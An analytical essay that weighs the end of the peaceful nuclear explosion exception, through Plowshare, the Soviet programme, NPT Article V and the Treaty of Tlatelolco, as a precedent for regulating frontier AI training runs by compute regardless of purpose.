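# The ban on peaceful nuclear explosions as a precedent for controlling AI training whatever its purpose

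## Background on peaceful nuclear explosions and AI training runs

A peaceful nuclear explosion (PNE) is a nuclear explosion that a state sets off for a declared civil purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from rock. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised PNEs as a category and promised members a share in any benefits. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

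Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would regulate a frontier training run, meaning the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time, because of its size. Like the 1996 ban on nuclear explosions (the CTBT), these rules would apply whatever the purpose, whether the developer wanted the model for medical research or for war. Whether states should control the largest training runs this way depends a good deal on why the exception for peaceful nuclear explosions ended. The precedent is weak if the exception ended because hardly anyone still wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosives, but it may be quite strong if the reason was that an outsider could not tell a civil explosion from a weapons test.

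### What the explosions were meant to do

A nuclear explosive releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) and in some cases also by fusing light ones (fusion). Its yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (kt) of TNT equivalent; the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kt. Fission leaves radioactive debris, and fusion leaves far less debris that is long-lived. After thermonuclear explosives, which use both processes, were developed, weapons scientists began to think that a relatively clean and cheap explosion might do useful engineering work.

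*Plowshare Program*, an official history from the U.S. Department of Energy, describes two broad types of work proposed for peaceful nuclear explosions. An explosion near the surface throws rock aside, which might help build canals, harbours, dams or a railway cutting. A deeply buried explosion stays underground, cracks the surrounding rock and can leave a cavity. That might help gas flow out of tight rock, prepare ore for leaching, or make room to store oil and gas.

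The pricing pushed planners towards very large projects. In May 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency then in charge of nuclear explosives, published projected charges for industrial users of $350,000 for a 10-kt explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, which was 200 times the energy for less than twice the price. The most ambitious plan was a new sea-level canal across Central America. *The Nuclear Testing Program* estimated that a route through Panama would have taken about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons. People would have had to leave the surrounding territory for the whole operation and several months afterwards.

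### Project Plowshare

The AEC set up Project Plowshare in 1957, naming it after the biblical line about beating swords into plowshares. Between December 1961 and May 1973 it carried out 27 nuclear tests with a total of 35 detonations, because some tests used several explosives at once.

Peaceful nuclear explosives overlapped with weapons from the start. In 1957 the AEC saw that the designs of peaceful and military devices were "very similar", and because it could not declassify them, it ran the whole programme at the Secret level. More than half of the American peaceful tests were tests of the explosives themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy's table lists 15 of the 27 as "device-development" experiments, most of them attempts at cleaner or otherwise improved explosives for excavation. The other 12 were experiments on rock, gas or the effects of an explosion.

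Sedan, the largest of the excavation experiments, tested whether nuclear explosives could make harbours and canals. On 6 July 1962 a 104-kt explosion at the Nevada Test Site successfully dug a crater 390 metres across and nearly 100 metres deep. It also produced more radioactive fallout than any other Plowshare test, with the highest concentrations in Iowa and South Dakota, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, an overview from the industry's trade body. The AEC then spent years developing excavation explosives that used much less fission, and by its own engineers' account made great progress, but it never dug a real canal or harbour. In December 1970 the commission that studied the Central American canal advised against basing any current decision on nuclear excavation. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a technical review of the programme, acknowledges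 that no one demonstrated the technical or economic feasibility of excavation for large projects.

Using nuclear explosions to release natural gas looked more promising. From 1967 to 1973, the government and industry ran three joint experiments that broke up rock that held gas too tightly for ordinary wells. After the first, Gasbuggy in New Mexico, production rose to six to eight times the earlier rate, according to *The Plowshare Program*, a publication of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory that had pressed for Plowshare. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the finances were a bigger problem. By 1974 the government and its partners had spent about $82 million on gas stimulation, and analysts estimated that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of it. Hydraulic fracturing was also emerging as a non-nuclear alternative.

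The fullest account of both national programmes is Nordyke's *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (1998). Nordyke, a former Livermore director for arms-control studies, is sympathetic to the technology, which makes his explanation of its failure more persuasive. He writes that engineers had cut the projected public radiation dose from the gas to under one percent of the natural background, but the American public still would not accept a product with any added radioactivity. The method also needed hundreds of wells over several decades to matter commercially. Sponsors lost interest after the US government raised their share of field costs from 50 to 90 percent. The Energy Department gives 30 June 1975 as the end of Plowshare, while Livermore and Nordyke give 1977, but the date of the last explosion, May 1973, is not disputed.

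### The Soviet programme

In September 1958 the chief Soviet delegate at a Geneva conference on atomic energy denounced Plowshare as a cover for continued bomb tests. Less than seven years later the Soviet Union began its own programme, "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", which became much larger than Plowshare. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *General Summary of the Soviet Underground Nuclear Test (UNT) program*, which works from the official Russian list, gives 124 peaceful tests with 135 explosives, more than one in six of all 715 Soviet nuclear tests. Nordyke counts 122, but he leaves out some experiments at the weapons test sites, which probably explains the difference. Some sources give 156 because they add 32 tests that helped to develop the industrial explosives.

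The first experiment was Chagan, on 15 January 1965, in a dry riverbed at the edge of the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan. The 140-kt explosion left a crater 408 metres across and 100 metres deep, much like Sedan's, and its raised lip dammed the river. By the following spring there were two lakes, one in the crater and one behind it, holding about 16 million cubic metres in total. Farmers were still watering cattle there in the 1990s.

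About a fifth of Chagan's radioactive products escaped into the air, and both the United States and Japan detected them over Japan. A 1963 treaty forbade underground explosions that spread debris across borders, so Washington complained. Chagan produced the most successful reservoir in the history of peaceful nuclear explosions, but American officials, who had the best monitoring equipment in the world, took the explosion for a large weapons test that had vented by accident. The Soviet government answered that the explosion had taken place deep underground and had leaked too little to matter, and after further exchanges the two sides let the issue drop.

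Most later Soviet explosions were smaller and stayed underground. Nordyke counts 39 for deep seismic sounding (sending shock waves through the Earth's crust to map its structure), 25 for storage cavities, 21 to stimulate oil and gas fields and five to put out burning gas wells. The gas-well explosions, four of which succeeded, are the best evidence that nuclear explosions could serve a peaceful purpose. A well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan had burned for almost three years, losing over 12 million cubic metres of gas a day, until a 30-kt explosion in 1966 squeezed it shut.

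Other results were less successful. Water got into the salt cavities, and almost half of those at the two main groups of sites failed. Gaseous radioactivity escaped at 26 sites, mostly when crews drilled back in or put the cavities to industrial use. The oil and gas results looked favourable on cost, yet the ministries never adopted the method on an industrial scale. Nordyke's overall verdict is fairly positive, but he notes that only a small fraction of the data had become public, so it is hard to know how far to trust it. He credits a more damaging point to James Schlesinger, an AEC commissioner in the early 1970s. PNEs could be economically significant only if engineers used them widely, which would mean a great many possible sources of radioactivity near people's homes. Russia was left with more than 100 sites that it must restrict and monitor forever.

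The main Soviet excavation plan was a canal to carry water from the Pechora river in the north towards the Volga and the Caspian Sea. It would have needed several hundred nuclear explosives, and its planners thought nuclear digging would cut the cost by a factor of two or three. The channel dug in a 1971 trial slumped, which showed that much of the route had the wrong geology. Environmental objections to diverting the river grew, and the 1963 treaty's rule on debris remained a problem. The last explosion in the Soviet peaceful programme took place on 6 September 1988. The following year Moscow stopped testing nuclear weapons and extended the moratorium to peaceful explosions.

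Plowshare ended mostly because of poor economics and public distrust, and the Soviet programme stopped as a by-product of a halt to weapons tests. Both programmes were over by the time the CTBT negotiations opened in 1994, so negotiators were closing an exception that its two main users had already abandoned. This makes the precedent harder to apply to AI, where companies are spending heavily on training.

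### The treaties in order

- 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground ones that spread radioactive debris beyond the state's own territory.
- 1968: the NPT opened for signature; its Article V promised members without nuclear weapons the potential benefits of peaceful explosions.
- 1974: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground weapons tests at 150 kt.
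- 1976: the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) put the same 150-kt cap on each individual peaceful explosion by the two countries.
- 1996: the CTBT opened for signature on 24 September, with a ban on all nuclear explosions and no peaceful exception.

The two middle treaties did not enter into force until December 1990, though both governments had pledged to observe the limits in the meantime.

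### What a frontier training run is

The AI models at issue here are very large mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of finding good values for them. In pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text (and often images or sound), cut into small pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make that prediction more accurate. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, and in the process it has learned a good deal of grammar, fact, programming and reasoning.

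Such a model is not yet much use as a product. Developers adapt it to particular tasks or behaviour through further training, called post-training. They show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. Post-training turns a general model into a coding agent or a customer-service assistant, and developers usually also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

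The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it uses in total. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips do. For pre-training there is a simple estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies roughly every parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the few large models with published figures, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported.

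Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the active parameters should go into the formula. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model generates large amounts of text that the pre-training token count doesn't include. This omission was minor a few years ago but has become more serious as developers have put more of their computation into post-training.

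Regulators like the measure for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before the run begins, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, at least among models of the same period. Very large runs need thousands of specialised chips, so a high compute threshold (a number of FLOP above which a rule applies) does not affect universities and small firms. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The number is a crude measure of danger because better methods keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires. It also resembles the yield of a nuclear explosion in measuring size but not purpose.

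Leading developers mostly do not publish how much computation they use in training, so figures for the largest runs are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some fifty times the EU threshold. It has also estimated that the computation used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year over the preceding decade or so. If that pace held after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though no one outside the companies has measured them.

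## Rules that depend on purpose and rules that ignore it

A purpose-based rule can allow an act done for one purpose and forbid a physically identical act done for another. A purpose-blind rule applies to the act whatever the actor intends. A ban on "nuclear weapon tests" is purpose-based, because a state could set off the same explosive at the same depth as a genuine experiment in canal digging without breaking the ban. A ban on "nuclear explosions" is purpose-blind, because it covers both.

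### Chemicals, germs and rockets

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is one of the clearest purpose-based rules in arms control. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack. Police may therefore use tear gas on rioters, but an army that uses the same gas as a method of warfare breaks the treaty. A ban on toxic chemicals that ignored purpose would have shut down much of the chemical industry.

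A state's intentions are harder to inspect than its stocks, so the criterion also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the purpose that the state claims for it. The same convention also includes a rule that ignores purpose, which limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin, whatever it wants them for.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. This test is a little more objective than the chemical formula, since a state cannot justify a warehouse full of anthrax by claiming good intentions. But it still depends on purpose, and "protective" is hard to apply because a laboratory that wants to test a vaccine may need the same agent an attacker would use. The article also bans weapons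 and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes. That ban depends on the designer's purpose, which is often evident from the object itself.

The United Nations Security Council moved in the opposite direction over North Korea's rockets. In 2006 it demanded that North Korea launch no more ballistic missiles. North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009 and could argue that the demand did not apply because, it said, the rocket carried a satellite. That June, after North Korea had also conducted a nuclear test, the Council widened its demand to cover "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Any rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses such technology. When North Korea put a satellite into orbit in December 2012, the Council condemned the launch without having to prove that the satellite was a pretence.

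The North Korean rule applies regardless of purpose, but only to North Korea. Other countries launch satellites on comparable rockets without breaking any rule. The NPT also treats states differently, which is separate from whether it treats civil and military explosions differently.

### Bans and jurisdiction

A rule that ignores purpose can ban every act of a certain kind, with no licences available, or it can require an authority's permission for each one. Many countries control civil explosives in the second way. A quarry company with a legitimate use for dynamite still has to apply for a licence, and will usually get one.

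*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a version for AI, a US-Chinese agreement that would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation unless the developer declared it and monitors could observe it. The rule would apply whatever the purpose of the training, but developers who met both conditions could proceed.

An inspector's job is easier when an authority has jurisdiction over every act of a given kind and requires each one to be declared, because an undeclared act is then a violation whatever its purpose. Under a purpose-based ban, an inspector who finds a suspicious act has to establish what it was for. Purpose can still matter under a duty to declare, when the authority decides which acts to permit. If it permits only civil acts, it has to judge the applicant's purpose, though the burden of proof now falls on the applicant. If it sets other conditions, such as keeping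 radioactive debris underground, it may not need to consider purpose at all.

The CTBT is a ban, so it is only indirect evidence for a licensing scheme. It suggests states will sometimes give up civil benefits altogether. Honest users would give up less under a licensing scheme, but it needs an authority that rival states trust to grant licenses.

### Two reasons to ignore purpose

One argument for a rule that ignores purpose is that if verifiers cannot tell permitted acts from forbidden ones, they can enforce only a rule that covers both. The other is that an act may cause harm whatever the actor intended. Sedan's fallout, for example, landed on Iowa and South Dakota just as it would have from a weapons test of the same design. This second argument better justifies the LTBT, which covers civil explosions as well as weapons tests.

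Chagan, the Soviet reservoir explosion, illustrates both kinds of rule. The United States mistook its purpose because it lacked evidence, but the debris over Japan would have been objectionable even if Washington had known about the reservoir from the start.

The two arguments fail under different conditions. Better inspection weakens the argument from evidence and may eventually defeat it. Anyone who relies on that argument also accepts that honest civil users do nothing wrong and lose out only because others cheat, so they have to show that the honest users are not losing too much. The argument from harm would hold even if inspectors could establish every user's intent, but better engineering weakens it, such as the low-fission explosives that the AEC spent years developing. It also applies only where the harm occurs, so fallout is a good reason to forbid nuclear excavation but a poor one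 to forbid an explosion that stays sealed a kilometre underground.

### Four meanings of "indistinguishable"

Someone who says that two acts are indistinguishable by purpose may mean any of four things, which are easy to confuse.

The AEC thought the explosive devices in Plowshare were nearly the same as nuclear weapons. If so, a state that holds a civil nuclear explosive already has something close to a bomb, even before it explodes anything.

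Whether two events look the same from outside depends on how close the observer can get. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, compare the nerve agent sarin with ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound. Both are clear, colourless, odourless liquids, so an inspector needs a sample to tell them apart. A claim that two events are indistinguishable is therefore incomplete unless it states what access the verifier has.

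A peaceful project can give an actor the same knowledge as a military one. A team that puts a satellite into orbit learns how to separate rocket stages and guide them in flight, and it can use those lessons on a missile. Likewise, the Plowshare tests of new explosives produced knowledge that could be used in weapons. Inspections cannot take such knowledge back, even if the declared purpose was sincere.

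Some products of peaceful activities can later be used for weapons. Uranium from a civil enrichment plant can be, after further enrichment, and so can many industrial chemicals, but the crater left by a peaceful nuclear explosion cannot. An AI training run produces a model, which the developer keeps and can adapt, so the possibility of a later change in use will matter much more for AI than it did for explosions.

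The question about the event is part of the argument from evidence. The questions about knowledge and products are mostly part of the argument from harm, because they concern what an act makes possible even when its declared purpose is true. The device matters to both arguments, because an inspector may learn little about its purpose by examining it, and its owner has a weapon whatever that purpose is.

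Anyone with tracking equipment could see that North Korea's satellite had gone into orbit, so the launch could be told apart from a missile test. The Security Council's rule makes more sense as a response to the rocket and knowledge that satellite launches share with missiles than as a response to difficulty telling the two apart.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Vaynman and Volpe's study is also the most systematic attempt to explain when the overlap between civil and military uses prevents arms control. They point out that almost all technology has both kinds of use, so the overlap alone cannot explain when arms control fails. Their theory begins with a familiar trade-off. States need enough information about each other to catch cheating, but the inspections that supply it can also expose secrets. Vaynman and Volpe trace each side to a property of the technology.

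The first property is distinguishability, the ease with which an observer can tell whether a state is pursuing military or civil activities. Four attributes determine it:

- physical characteristics, such as size and shape;
- how far the civil and military paths of development overlap;
- whether states deploy the two versions in visibly different ways;
- how quickly someone could convert the civil version to military use.

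When distinguishability is low, states need more intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect violations.

The second is integration, meaning how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civil economy. Vaynman and Volpe assess it by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the inspected state. Inspectors who visit a civil drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones might learn how the country would build all its military drones, as well as the design of a valuable commercial power system. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to worry more about military secrets than commercial ones.

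Each property can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Distinguishability | Integration | What the theory predicts | Episodes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The best prospects for agreement | 2: long-range rockets after 1970, early space technology |
| Low | Low | Some agreements, narrow in scope and with intrusive inspections | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology |
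| High | High | Some agreements, which states verify through their own intelligence or restricted inspections | 16, mostly conventional weapons |
| Low | High | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5: cyber weapons, recent drones, space after 1970, motor vehicles, biology after 1953 |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They identified 24 and split five of them into two periods because the scores changed over time, making 29 episodes. For each episode they scored the two properties as high or low, with separate scores for military and civil integration. They then read treaties and negotiation records to see whether problems of detection or disclosure had shaped the result. They judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

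Rockets and space technology, two of the five that changed category, are the most persuasive evidence, because the same two superpowers negotiated before and after the change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for their space programme as for their missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American intelligence could now easily tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles.

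Space technology became harder to control as its uses multiplied and peaceful spacecraft became harder to tell apart from weapons. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspection clauses. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections would reveal too much.

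Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as indistinguishable, meaning that its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, but isolated. States accepted intrusive inspections of their civil plants because inspectors would learn little about the rest of their forces. But this result concerns the production of nuclear fuel and fissile material. The study's appendix lists the NPT and several later non-proliferation agreements among the nuclear outcomes, but no test-ban treaty, so the theory's success with nuclear agreements is not evidence about peaceful explosions.

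### Where the theory is weak

The count of 23 successes overstates the support for the theory, because 22 of the 29 episodes fall in the two middle categories, where the theory predicts "modest prospects" and is consistent with either an agreement or a failure. The failed missile talks of the 1960s and the Chemical Weapons Convention are in the same category, and both count as strong support. In these categories the theory really predicts only the form of an agreement, which it does fairly well. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, for example, had no inspections, because battleships are easy to tell from cargo ships and navies could check on each other from outside.

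Vaynman and Volpe's boldest prediction is about the dead zone, but only five technologies fall in it. One of these, biology, has a treaty. They count motor vehicles as strong support for the prediction, although their appendix reports no attempt to limit them, yet they score hypersonic vehicles as neutral because other factors had made arms control unattractive. The remaining three technologies in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones and satellites, for which states considered limits and failed to agree.

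The comparison between chemistry and biology is more troubling. After 1953 both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civil integration, yet the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has none. Vaynman and Volpe explain this by asking whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each negotiation. Chemical firms were already used to domestic inspectors and had relatively few secrets left by the 1990s, while biotechnology firms had many and fought inspections hard. The explanation is sensible, but it comes from studying the negotiations, so the scores could not have predicted the difference. It also suggests that an industry's age and habits can matter as much as how widespread it is.

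Politics also explains part of the biological case. The United States accepted a treaty without verification partly because it saw little military value in germ weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union, which had in fact invested heavily in them, would have little reason to cheat.

Later writers have mostly extended the theory to AI. Vaynman and Volpe are very pessimistic about AI, but they are extrapolating, since it is not among their 24 technologies and they deliberately left out means of production such as high-performance computers. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written by an OpenAI employee, argues that distinguishability varies over a technology's development, so a single score may hide a stage at which monitoring is feasible. For example, states cooperate in tracking fissile material while they compete in deploying nuclear weapons. Daley also finds the categories too coarse. He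 places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are big and fixed, and biology, where the same fermenter can make beer or a weapon.

Daley adds that no instrument can settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban and Washington wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. "Indistinguishable" is also a political judgement, since in practice it means that some government finds the remaining uncertainty too great. Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He concludes from nuclear arms control that substantial preparation, including inspection methods that protect secrets, could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level that states have managed before.

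Vaynman and Volpe assume that states want to restrict a technology's military use and keep its civil use, so states need to tell the two apart. For the question of peaceful explosions, the largest gap in their theory is that it omits the option of banning an activity whatever its purpose. Verifiers of such a ban need to establish only whether the activity took place, though even that may be difficult.

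A ban that ignores purpose gives up all civil uses, and that loss grows as the technology becomes more integrated into the civil economy. On Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, peaceful nuclear explosions would probably score low on both distinguishability and integration, which calls for a narrow agreement with intrusive inspections. States could also accept the ban because, by 1994, losing the explosions would have affected hardly any industry. A technology in the "dead zone" is highly integrated, and its military and civil uses are hard to distinguish. It has the strongest need for a rule that ignores purpose, because inspections are unlikely to separate its uses without unacceptable drawbacks, but banning it would also cause the greatest loss of civil uses.

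## What Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The NPT was meant to spread the civil benefits of nuclear explosions without spreading the explosives. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" to anyone, or to help other states make them. Article II commits all other members not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. "Other nuclear explosive devices" covers explosives for civil projects such as canals and gas fields, so whether a state may own a device does not depend on the device's purpose. Article V offers the states that accept this rule a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions, which someone else would have to carry out for them.

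The treaty restricts other civil nuclear technology much less. Article IV protects every member's right to use nuclear energy peacefully, as long as it respects the first two articles. Under Article III, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civil material has not gone into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. A member may therefore run a uranium enrichment plant, which could supply a bomb, but may not own a nuclear explosive meant for digging a harbour. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, points out that earlier supply contracts had ruled out only military uses. In his view, the NPT was the first agreement to bar most of the world's states from a peaceful use of fission.

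### Why the ban covered civil explosives

The superpowers negotiated the treaty largely through the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they chaired jointly. At first they were concerned with weapons, and above all with whether West Germany might get a share in NATO's nuclear weapons. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) reproduces a text that Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US arms control agency, discussed privately with the Soviet delegate in the summer of 1966. The text mentioned only nuclear weapons. On 9 August, a day after their second conversation, Fisher raised peaceful explosions in the committee. He argued that no state could learn to set them off without also learning to set off weapons, so the treaty should cover both.

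The fullest account of what followed is Shaker (1980), *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Shaker, who served in Egypt's delegation at the Geneva negotiations, favoured the wider ban. He reports that the delegates unanimously considered nuclear explosives for civil use indistinguishable from weapons. India and Brazil, the main opponents, did not deny that the technology was the same, but they disagreed about what this implied.

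Brazil argued that nuclear research would eventually need explosions, and that banning them would not stop weapons, because a state could build a bomb without testing it. It also argued that a state with a civil explosive would still be several steps from a weapon, and compared the ban to forbidding peaceful countries to make conventional explosives for industry.

The point about testing is correct, but it supports the other side's case, because if a state can have a working bomb without exploding one, the treaty has to control the device itself. Brazil was also partly right about the further steps, since a device lowered down a shaft is not yet a warhead that fits on a missile. But those steps are probably easier than the ones already taken, and a neighbouring state could hardly know whether engineers had started on them.

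Governments license conventional explosives such as dynamite even though a saboteur could use them. The technical similarity between peaceful nuclear explosives and weapons therefore cannot justify a ban by itself. The case for a ban also depends on how much damage a single misused device could do.

India's objection was mainly about sovereignty. Its delegate said in June 1967 that Switzerland makes no cars, but that this does not mean the Swiss would sign away the right to make them. India would rather import peaceful explosives than build them, but it wanted to make that decision itself. India and Brazil also feared permanent dependence on the nuclear-weapon states for an important technology. Brazil proposed formal amendments, which only India supported, and the superpowers rejected them, arguing that they would create a loophole in the treaty.

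Some states accepted the ban only conditionally. Japan argued that it should lapse if anyone found a way to tell peaceful devices from weapons, and Italy put the same view in writing when it signed the treaty in January 1969. Shaker doubts that anyone could invent a nuclear explosive that would not work as a weapon. The AEC's low-fission explosives would not have met the condition, because they reduced the fallout but were still powerful bombs.

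### The article clause by clause

In March 1967 the United States proposed five principles for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, to be settled in a separate agreement. The superpowers' matching drafts of the treaty that August mentioned the subject only in the preamble, which creates no duties. In September Mexico proposed a full article based largely on the American principles. The January 1968 drafts included a version of it, and Mexico won further changes at the UN General Assembly that May.

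The January version had obliged members only "to co-operate". In the final text, each party undertakes "to take appropriate measures to ensure" that non-nuclear members receive the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". The duty falls on every party because Britain had objected to Mexico's first version, which put the duty on the nuclear-weapon states. Britain had no programme and did not want to be obliged to develop a technology that might be useless on crowded islands.

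Replacing "co-operate" with a stronger verb did not make the duty much more definite. In May 1968, before the change, India complained that the text contained no binding commitment to provide anything. In 1970 the AEC told Congress that the final article set no level of effort or timetable and did not require work on any particular application. The AEC and the State Department also held that the article covered only the commercial sale of developed applications, so the United States had no duty to carry out experiments abroad.

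Mexico also added the phrases "appropriate international observation" and "in accordance with this Treaty". The second confirms that a supplier may not hand over the device or its design. The "appropriate international procedures" were to cover matters such as public safety, whether a project made economic sense, and which requests had priority.

Article V required the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions to be available "on a non-discriminatory basis". American officials took this to mean that foreign customers would pay no more for a device than domestic ones, and that suppliers would not use access for political bargaining. Governments disagreed about whether states outside the treaty could have the service too. The superpowers at first wanted to reserve it for parties to the treaty. Mexico wanted to include any state that had renounced nuclear weapons in a binding international agreement,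 while Brazil and India wanted it open to every member of the IAEA.

In 1975 the first conference to review the NPT accepted that non-members could also receive the service, under the same kind of observation. Shaker thinks the nuclear-weapon states hoped this would dissuade non-members from building their own explosives. The aim was sensible, but the decision also gave states less reason to join the treaty.

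The charge for the explosive had to be "as low as possible" and exclude research and development. The State Department reasoned that the United States would have paid for this research anyway, much of it for weapons. Shaker cites an estimate that a device might cost a customer about $350,000 per megaton on these terms, against some $50 million if the customer had to pay for its development.

This was a subsidy, but only for the explosive. The customer would still pay for the materials, manufacture and firing, and for most of the related engineering. For a canal through Panama, a 1965 estimate put explosives and firing at roughly 15 percent of the total cost. Malta and Mexico suggested further measures, including a voluntary fund for poor countries and free transport of the devices, but Article V contains neither.

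Members could obtain the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions through "an appropriate international body", under a special agreement, or directly from a supplier, under a bilateral agreement. Sweden tried to remove the bilateral route, which some delegations feared would favour a supplier's friends or conceal military cooperation, but the superpowers kept it. The final text also required negotiations on the special agreement to begin "as soon as possible" after the treaty entered into force, the only part of Article V that resembled a deadline.

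### A service with the device in foreign hands

Under this arrangement, no customer would own a nuclear explosive. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told the Senate that in the American version the United States would make the device, carry it from the assembly plant to the site, lower it into place, arm it and fire it. The United States would also review the customer's plans for health and safety. The host government would make the local arrangements and pay for the service.

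Because a nuclear-weapon state kept custody of the device, no one had to distinguish a civil explosive from a weapon. That state already had weapons, so one more explosive in its hands changed little, and the host country never acquired the device.

In June 1972, the IAEA's board adopted guidelines for observing such explosions. Observers would watch the device around the clock, starting when it entered the host country or, if it arrived on the supplier's own transport, when it left that transport. Their first task was to confirm that the supplier never lost control of the device. They also had to confirm that the explosion matched its declared purpose, without learning how the device worked.

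These aims conflicted. Some experts had suggested declassifying civil designs so that outsiders could be more confident that an explosion was not a weapons experiment, but publishing the designs would have helped other states make bombs. Shaker describes a compromise in which the supplier would disclose only a device's effects, such as how much earth it would move or how much rock it would crush. Even measuring these could yield information about weapon effects, so the instruments would have to be kept to the minimum the job required.

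International observation applied only to explosions in non-nuclear-weapon states. Sweden had wanted an international body to license every peaceful explosion under a future comprehensive test ban, including those the superpowers carried out at home, but the superpowers declined. They had little reason to disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion while they were still free to test weapons underground, but a ban on all weapons tests would have given them one.

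### The rival readings of Tlatelolco

Latin American governments had faced the same problem slightly earlier. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, prohibits nuclear weapons in Latin America. But its Article 18 allows members to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, including "explosions which involve devices similar to those used in nuclear weapons". The same paragraph requires members to respect the rest of the treaty, particularly Article 1, which bans nuclear weapons, and Article 5, which defines them.

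Brazil, Argentina and Nicaragua read this as a right to set off peaceful explosions, and Brazil recorded its view that it could do so by its own means. Mexico's Alfonso García Robles, the treaty's chief architect, replied that a state would first have to show that its explosion did not require a nuclear weapon as defined in Article 5, which experts agreed was impossible. On his reading, members could not make or acquire nuclear explosives until someone developed one that would not work as a weapon.

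The definition of a nuclear weapon in Article 5 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco supports Mexico's position. It covers any device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and has "a group of characteristics" suited to warlike use, so the owner's intention does not matter. A draft from the spring of 1966 had defined a weapon partly by its intended military use and had allowed members to develop peaceful explosives under certain arrangements, but the negotiators later dropped the test of intention. The American Atomic Energy Act still defined an atomic weapon by the device's "principal purpose".

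But the negotiators kept the words about similar devices, which are hard to explain if the treaty forbids all such devices. The words make some sense if a foreign supplier fires the device, since Article 18 also allows members to collaborate with third parties. Article 18 would then be much like Article V, though its wording is loose enough that Brazil's reading was not absurd.

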